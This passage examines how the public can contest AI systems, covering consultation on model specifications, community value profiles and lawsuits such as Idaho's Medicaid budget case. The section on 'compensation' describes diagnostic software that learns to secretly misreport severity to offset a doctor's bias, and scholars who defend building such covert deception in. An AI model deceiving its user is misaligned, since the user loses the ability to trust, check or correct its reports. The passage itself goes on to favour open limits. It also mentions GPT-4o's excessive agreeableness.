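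In September 2025, OpenAI announced several improvements to the document based on the public's input. It didn't specify in the announcement which sentences had changed as a result, so participants would have to compare the versions to find out. OpenAI's notes on its three later updates, in October and December 2025 and August 2026, mention no new survey. Anthropic wrote its January 2026 constitution with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but didn't put it to a public vote.

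### What consultation leaves out

A sample of 1,000 people can be good enough to measure what most people want. If the developer draws it at random, the result for a yes-or-no question is usually within about three percentage points of the truth. But it will include only about ten people from a group that makes up 1% of the population. That is too few to measure the group's views reliably, and those views could easily differ from everyone else's on how an assistant should talk to them. A worldwide survey of that size also provides little information about any one country.

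Critics' more basic objection is that the company keeps all the power. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) reviews this criticism. One group of researchers it discusses warns of "participation washing", in which a company takes people's ideas and time and gives them no influence in return. Another compared participatory AI projects with Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, whose top rungs give citizens a share of the decision, and found that most of the projects only informed or consulted people. A third study found that participation usually comes after developers have made the main design decisions.

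OpenAI's survey fits this description in part. The company wrote the specification first, then asked people what they thought of it and decided by itself which disagreements to act on. Dozens of people have written parts of the text, anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and OpenAI says that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version, but none of this gives anyone outside the company a vote. Still, it would be unfair to call the survey a mere show, because OpenAI changed the text, published the data and admitted that it had rejected some proposals.

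Giving the public more power is also difficult in practice because training a leading model can cost more than a billion dollars. Elmqvist and colleagues doubt that any community-based process can overcome barriers of that size, and they cite work describing a "participatory ceiling" on how much control communities can have over such models. Their proposals therefore mostly concern existing models that people adapt for a school, a factory or a profession. Participation can achieve a great deal at that level. In one project they describe, contributors without formal training helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages.

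### Communities that write their own values

In *Infrastructuring Contestability*, Mayer (2025) proposes moving decisions about an AI assistant's values away from the developer altogether. Communities would write value profiles, which are lists of priorities, rights and duties in a form software can read. Each user would choose which profiles to apply in which situations, and every AI app would have to follow them. Fixed "meta-rules" would apply to everyone and override any profile.

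One of his examples is a profile from a community concerned with fair commerce, which includes the rule that cancelling a subscription must not take more steps than signing up. If a user switched this profile on, software that designs web pages for her could not make her go through six screens to cancel something she had ordered in two.

The man could use the same system for the job offer. He might belong to a professional association whose profile favours taking on challenges, and to a church whose profile gives more weight to family. If he switched on both, the app would find a conflict, and Mayer wants it to make such conflicts visible. Being told that his profiles conflict would give him a reason, which he doesn't get now, to think that the answer depends on a value judgement.

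A member who dislikes a community's profile could argue for changing it. If she lost, she and others could split off with their own version, as programmers do with open-source software. A profile therefore resembles a living tradition more than a developer's specification does, because members who disagree can change what later users get.

Nobody has tested the proposal, and Mayer lists several problems with it himself. Communities could become more rigid and divided from one another. Rich ones could produce better profiles than poor ones, majorities could ignore minorities among their own members, and people with bad intentions could infiltrate a community or write a deceptive profile. Most users would also have little patience for managing multiple profiles. If 95% of them never opened the menu, the developer's default would still apply to nearly everyone.

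Even with a profile, the developer's model would still have to interpret vague instructions such as "give weight to family". Mayer suggests that independent bodies check whether apps apply profiles properly. These bodies would need many paired tests to tell whether a profile had changed the advice or only its vocabulary.

### Values that users should not be able to remove

The man's partner has no say in which profiles he chooses, which is one reason not to let users change everything. If he tells the assistant to help him hide the job offer from her until he has signed the contract, she is the one who would suffer if it obeyed. Swaminathan and Danks (2024) argue in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* that even a personalised system shouldn't defer entirely to its user, because some people have values that harm others.

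They point out a danger in the way a system might resist. Imagine a doctor who likes performing interesting surgery and therefore tends to judge patients as sicker than they are. She works with diagnostic software that learns from experience, and its training rewards it when the final diagnosis is accurate. If the software reports severity *r* and the doctor always adds *b*, she ends up with *r* + *b*. The true severity is *s*, so the software does best by reporting

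*r* = *s* − *b*

Suppose a patient is at 5 on a ten-point scale and the doctor adds 2 to whatever score the software reports. The software learns to report 3, which she raises to 5, and the patient gets the right treatment. The software learned to mislead her without being told to, because it was adapting to her while pursuing a goal that she didn't fully share.

Swaminathan and Danks call this compensation and think that designers may sometimes build it in on purpose, even without telling the user. They give conditions that are enough to justify it:

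1. There is good evidence that the user's values harm someone.
2. That person, if reasonable, would consent to the compensation if told about it in advance.
3. The general goal is much more important than the user's own goal, and is achievable.
4. The system compensates no more than it needs to.
5. It actively limits the harm that the compensation does.

The second condition depends on what the patient would accept, not what the doctor would. Since the doctor doesn't know about the adjustment, she can't object to it, even if the designers have misjudged her and she was right about the patients. Swaminathan and Danks also warn that secret compensation can escalate. A doctor who feels that she never gets enough surgery for her patients may start adding 3, and the software then subtracts 3. If she finds out, she may stop trusting the software altogether.

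An open limit avoids most of this. The software could report 5 and tell the doctor that her diagnoses tend to be higher than the evidence supports. She might ignore the warning, so openness may protect fewer patients than deception would. But she could also contest it, perhaps by showing that her patients come from a clinic that sends her the worst cases. In the same way, an assistant that won't help the man deceive his partner should refuse openly rather than quietly write him a less convincing lie.

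Deciding how many values to fix is harder. Almost everyone would accept a rule against helping to build biological weapons. A rule that the assistant must always bring up the interests of the user's partner, even if the user asks it not to, would protect some partners but annoy users who have already talked everything over at home. It would also impose one view of relationships on millions of users, including those leaving an abusive partner. Fixed rules are much easier to justify for preventing serious harm to other people than for deciding how to balance legitimate ways of living.

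OpenAI gives a similar reason for having few root-level rules. Mayer would have a wider set of fixed rules, based on human rights, existing law and widely accepted ethical norms. His list includes a commitment to ecological sustainability, and an airline building a booking assistant might dispute what that requires.

A value that no user can switch off should still be open to challenge. A driver can't set her own speed limit, but she can campaign to change it, and in a democracy somebody has to set the limit and defend it. Mayer recognises this by requiring broad democratic processes to legitimise his "non-negotiable" rules. OpenAI and Anthropic write their own fixed rules and can rewrite them whenever they like.

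### Who has to answer

| Route | Does anyone have to answer an objection? | Can the person appeal against a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions or correction in conversation | The assistant replies, but nobody at the developer has to | No, though the user can rephrase the request or leave |
| Rating or reporting an answer | No | No |
| Commenting on a published specification | No, though OpenAI invites comments and has adopted some | No |
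| Taking part in a public survey | Only if the organiser chooses to report what it did with the results | No |
| Changing a community's value profile (proposed) | The community, if its own rules require it | A dissenting group can split off |

The companies could fill in much of the second column without giving up control. OpenAI has already sorted one set of public disagreements into those it would adopt, defer or set aside. It could do the same every year with the objections people send in, and publish its reasons for each refusal, without names. A person who objected to the tobacco example would then find out whether anyone had considered the objection, and the next person to raise it would know which argument to answer.

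An appeal is more difficult, because whoever hears it might end up deciding how much weight careers and families deserve. But an outside panel could be limited to checking whether the developer had looked at the evidence, whether its reasons addressed the objection, and whether the assistant behaved as the developer claimed. If any check failed, the developer would have to reconsider, though it could still reach the same conclusion. The panel would need members the developer didn't choose and access to the model for testing. It should also accept objections from people who have never opened the app, since the man's partner can't rate a conversation she hasn't seen.

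## Lawsuits, protests and campaigns against AI systems

No such panel exists, so people whose objections a developer ignores, whose appeals fail or who never had a right to appeal have to find another way to put pressure on the developer. They sue, strike, march, sign petitions or go to the newspapers.

### A study of 43 disputes

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* follows 43 lawsuits, protests and campaigns against AI systems from the first complaint to the latest result. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit". They added cases from two earlier studies and from the news, which gave them 87 candidates. They kept a case only if identifiable people had made a concrete demand of an identifiable organisation, so manifestos and general online discussion didn't count. They stopped adding cases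 when new ones no longer added anything to their categories. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence.

The study distinguishes four kinds of challenger. Affected individuals usually react to a personal loss. Public-interest groups support these individuals, or act for people when the harm is spread too thinly for any one of them to sue. Unions, professional bodies and employees often object before anything has gone wrong. Regulators count as challengers when they lack the power to enforce their decisions.

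People who sue, protest or campaign against AI systems contest five things: a system's outputs, its design, the setting in which an organisation uses it, the organisation's own conduct, and the physical infrastructure behind AI, such as data centres. The first three roughly match objections to the output, to the rule or value, and to the use of the system at all. Wrong facts about a person have no category of their own, perhaps because such errors seldom reach the news when an organisation can simply correct the record.

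The study sorts results into four levels. The people harmed may get compensation or have their benefits restored. The organisation may repair or withdraw the system. A law, policy or service may change in ways that affect more than that system. In other cases, little has changed so far. One dispute can produce several of these results.

The sample cannot show how often challenges succeed. Suppose 1,000 people complain about automated decisions, 990 give up unnoticed, and five of the ten who reach the newspapers win. A study of newspaper cases would find a success rate of 50%, when the true rate is 0.5%. The two earlier studies also dealt partly with systems that organisations had abandoned, so the sample probably contains too many withdrawals.

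### How organisations push back

The researchers found six common responses to a challenge:

| Response | Example | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about fares, was a separate legal entity | A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive at the US National Eating Disorders Association accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | The association suspended the chatbot after others confirmed the problem |
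| Restrict who can challenge, and where | Arkansas argued that people whose home-care hours it had cut must finish its internal appeals before suing | The state's supreme court rejected the argument |
| Defend the system | Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work" after a false face match led to a pregnant woman's arrest | A judge dismissed much of her lawsuit, but the police changed their policies |
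| Withhold information | Confidentiality agreements stopped officials in Peculiar, Missouri, from telling residents about a planned data centre | Residents organised, and the town removed data centres from its permitted land uses |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon said it would appeal against a €32 million French fine for monitoring warehouse workers | It continued the monitoring in the meantime |

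An organisation that denies responsibility may be right, since people sometimes blame the wrong company. The study accepts that officials may be right to blame a human operator, and the other defences may also be valid. But even a bad defence takes up the challengers' time, and they usually have less money to pay for that time than the organisation does.

### Fourteen years in Idaho

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for some disabled adults in Idaho to live at home instead of in an institution. The longest dispute in the study began in July 2011, when the state wrote to tell many of them that it was reducing their yearly budgets, which it now calculated with a software tool. The lawsuit that followed alleged cuts of up to 40%, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in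 Idaho*.

An assessor filled in a form about each person's needs. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

When people asked why their budgets had been cut, the state called the reasons "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties organisation that represented them. The Associated Press (2016) reported that officials later offered to share the information with the 12 residents who were suing if they kept it secret. The residents refused. If they had accepted, they would have learned how the state had calculated their budgets, but they couldn't have warned anyone else.

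The plaintiffs argued that the US Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled them to a fair chance to dispute a cut before losing the benefit. They didn't have to prove what the right budget was. The court stopped the cuts and made the state disclose its calculations, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2015.

The US District Court for the District of Idaho, in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), described how the state started with 3,512 people's records for the tool but could use only 733. One of the discarded records gave someone a budget of $24 million. The state's own staff estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for 10% to 15% of participants, or 360 to 540 of about 3,600 people. Before the state abolished human reconsideration, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. The share of all budgets that needed raising was presumably lower, since people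 with the worst cuts had the most reason to ask for a review.

Appeals did little to correct these mistakes. A hearing officer could send a case back but could not change a budget. Programme managers could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Nobody had defined that phrase, and the managers gave no reasons when they refused. The assessor's booklet was inadmissible at hearings because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the state paid nobody specifically to help them appeal. The court found that both the tool and the appeals violated due process. It told the state to write standards, give reasons, find a competent helper for everyone who appealed, and let people use the booklet as evidence.

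The plaintiffs contested facts (the assessors' scores), outputs (the budgets) and the state's conduct. They barely challenged the value behind the appeals. Idaho's legislature had decided in 2011 that only health and safety could justify a larger budget. The court required the state to define that standard, but not to broaden it to cover reasons such as seeing friends or keeping a job.

In January 2017 the court approved a settlement in which Idaho agreed to replace the tool, ideally within two years. The court later set a deadline of June 2022, which the state missed. The publisher of the replacement assessment refused to let participants see the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), the court ruled that using the assessment while hiding the manual "defies logic", and the publisher stopped working with Idaho.

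In November 2024 the US District Court for the District of Idaho appointed an outside expert, known as a special master, to supervise the work. In March 2025 it held the state's health department in contempt. Its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) acknowledges the department's "serious and significant efforts" but finds that the department had not taken every reasonable step. In January 2026 the state was "back to square one" and still looking for a new method, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

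The delay has hurt participants less than the missed deadlines suggest. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* says that until the new method is ready, each participant will get the highest budget they have received since July 2011. It also promises them help with appeals from trained, paid people. But the dispute has also given politicians an argument for cutting spending. News From The States describes a 2026 bill to cut payments to care providers by $21.8 million. Some lawmakers argued that earlier raises had been meant partly for a budget tool that never came into use.

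### Teachers who could not check their scores

Houston's teachers made a similar argument about their jobs. The city's school district evaluated them with EVAAS, software that estimates how much each teacher adds to pupils' test results. The supplier treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not check whether a low score was right. The teachers' union sued in 2014.

In 2017 a federal judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial. He thought the supplier could keep its secrets, but that a public body might then have to stop using secret scores to make decisions about people's jobs. He rejected a broader claim that using the scores at all was irrational. The district settled that October. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* records that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't challenge.

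The teachers contested the output and one use of it, and they won on that use. They did not get a ruling on the value question of whether rising test results are a good measure of teaching.

Houston's dispute ended after three years and Idaho's has lasted more than fourteen, though both groups relied on due process. One reason is that Houston could stop dismissing teachers over these scores, since head teachers can also assess them by watching lessons. Idaho still needs some method for setting thousands of budgets every year.

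### A-level grades in 2020

British students got a grading algorithm withdrawn within days. Their A-levels, the exams that decide university places, had been cancelled because of the pandemic, so England's exams regulator calculated grades instead. Teachers supplied a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. The software then set each school's spread of grades, based largely on its results in earlier years, and gave those grades to students in rank order. If nobody at a school had recently got the top grade in physics, even a brilliant physics student there was unlikely to get it.

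Nearly 40% of the calculated grades were lower than the teachers' own, and state schools suffered most. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust" and "dependable". Students protested in the streets, some with signs that read "Your algorithm does not know me", as Balayn and colleagues recall. The government soon replaced the calculated grades with the teachers' grades, and senior officials resigned.

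The students contested the outputs, but the sign also reflects a dispute about values. The regulator wanted grades to mean the same as in other years, and teachers' grades were generous on average. The students thought it wrong to mark someone down because of how earlier pupils at the same school had done, even if this kept national results steady. Many also objected to using an algorithm to set grades at all.

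The students won on all these points, and it helped that the government already had the teachers' grades and could switch to them at once. By switching, the country accepted a different trade-off. Far more students than usual got top grades, and universities had to find room for many they had not planned for.

### The Dutch benefits scandal

Dutch parents whom the tax authority wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud fought for much longer. At first they mostly contested the facts of their own cases, by sending in missing papers or showing that they had paid their share of the childcare bill. But officials could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, and the courts allowed this for years, so a parent who proved one payment might still lose the whole year's benefit over another.

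This changed when lawyers, journalists and members of parliament connected the cases. The dispute then also became one about values, including how harsh the repayments were and whether a second nationality should be treated as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry followed in 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state has been paying compensation and working on reforms since then.

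The scandal shows the limits of contesting only the software. A more accurate risk score would have sent officials after different parents, but any who had made a small mistake could still have faced a ruinous bill. The parents needed to change the repayment rule, which people had written and courts had upheld.

### What makes a challenge succeed

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* identifies five factors that affect the outcome:

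- how concrete the harm is, and whether people can trace it to someone
- whether challengers have allies and publicity
- what it would cost the organisation to give in, and whether it has an alternative
- whether anyone can enforce a ruling or a promise
- how the challengers define the problem

Two disputes about data show the importance of enforcement. Authors sued Anthropic in the United States over its use of pirated books to train AI models, and the company agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. European regulators fined Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million. Clearview, a US company that built a facial recognition service from photos it had collected online, has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction. Both groups of challengers had evidence and allies, but only the authors had a court that could make the company comply.

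Employee protests at Google show how much the outcome depends on what the company would lose by giving in. In 2018 more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. Hundreds of workers later protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Its terms prevent Google from withdrawing its services, and the protests have not ended the contract.

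The researchers also claim that strength in one factor can't make up for weakness in another. That is plausible, but they derived the factors from 43 cases whose results they mostly knew already. A better test would be to rate new disputes on the five factors early and see whether the ratings predict the results.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users have also campaigned over the character of an AI assistant. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model was colder. Some relied on GPT-4o for creative work, and others felt they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

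On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that their feedback had led it to make newer models warmer and add settings for tone. Users protested and signed petitions again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI restored the model in 2025 because users' arguments persuaded it or because of commercial pressure. The users' best argument was that a company shouldn't abruptly remove something people have built their work or daily lives around. That applies equally to free users, yet only subscribers, who could cancel their payments, got the model back. This may suggest commercial pressure, but the cost of running an extra model for everyone might also explain it.

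The 2026 announcement partly answered people who wanted warmth by offering a warmer new model with adjustable settings. But the 0.1% figure is no answer to someone who says the loss matters a great deal to them, because it only shows how few people would miss the model. In a service with 100 million daily users, 0.1% would still be 100,000 people. It is also not obvious that two weeks is plenty of notice.

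The campaign's early success doesn't show that the users were right about the model. OpenAI had earlier found GPT-4o too agreeable after an update, and by 2026 several families were suing the company over deaths that followed long conversations with the model. An assistant's warmth may comfort some users and harm others. A company that responded to arguments would have to weigh these claims against each other and explain its decision, regardless of which side had more subscribers.

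### Why a slant is harder to fight than a refusal

GPT-4o's users could organise because the model disappeared from the app suddenly, and they could compare its replacement with what they remembered. If the assistant had always favoured careers over relationships, or had drifted that way over a year, they would have had no sudden change to react to.

The Idaho plaintiffs had even more information. Each had a letter that gave a dollar figure and named the department responsible, and the state knew who all the participants were, so sixteen of them could sue on behalf of about 3,600.

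The man who took the job in another city has none of this. He can't show that the assistant's advice ended his relationship, and he doesn't know whom to blame, which Balayn and colleagues call the "many hands" problem. He also can't find others who took similar advice. They don't know that they belong to a group, and their former partners may not know that an assistant was involved.

Even a rejection can be hard to challenge when responsibility is divided. Job applicants sued Workday, which sells screening software to employers, for discrimination. Workday replied that the employers made the hiring decisions. The court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 it gave preliminary approval for applicants across the country to join. The case remains unresolved. Those applicants at least know that they were turned down, whereas finding everyone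 who asked an AI assistant about a job offer would require searching private conversations.

An audit that revealed a slant could still give a newspaper or a regulator something to act on.

### When pressure works before anyone wins

A campaign can succeed without a named victim, or before any victim has won in court. Character.AI runs chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 a mother sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots. Other families also sued, public-interest groups coordinated the cases, and the Texas attorney general opened an investigation. In October 2025, before any court had decided any of the families' claims, the company announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18.

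In that case the harm was severe and the families could name the company. Apple, by contrast, gave in to objections about a system that had not yet harmed anyone. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its cloud storage. Privacy groups and security researchers objected that governments might demand searches for other material. Apple paused the plan the next month and later cancelled it. The dispute was about values, since both sides wanted to protect children but disagreed about how much privacy to risk.

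San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by city agencies also came from a campaign to prevent harm. In 2019 a coalition of 26 organisations, drawing on a long history of police surveillance, persuaded the city's elected board to pass it. Such victories can be temporary. A lawsuit in 2024 alleged that the police had got around the ban by asking others to run searches for them, and voters that year allowed the police to adopt some surveillance tools before seeking approval.

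Apple's critics and the San Francisco coalition knew what they were opposing before it reached the public. Such advance knowledge is the main thing people lack when a developer changes its assistant's values. If OpenAI or Anthropic announced a planned change to its assistant's advice on work and relationships a month ahead, with examples of the old and new answers, people who disagreed would know specifically what to object to and by when. They would also have a way to find each other, which the man with the job offer did not have.
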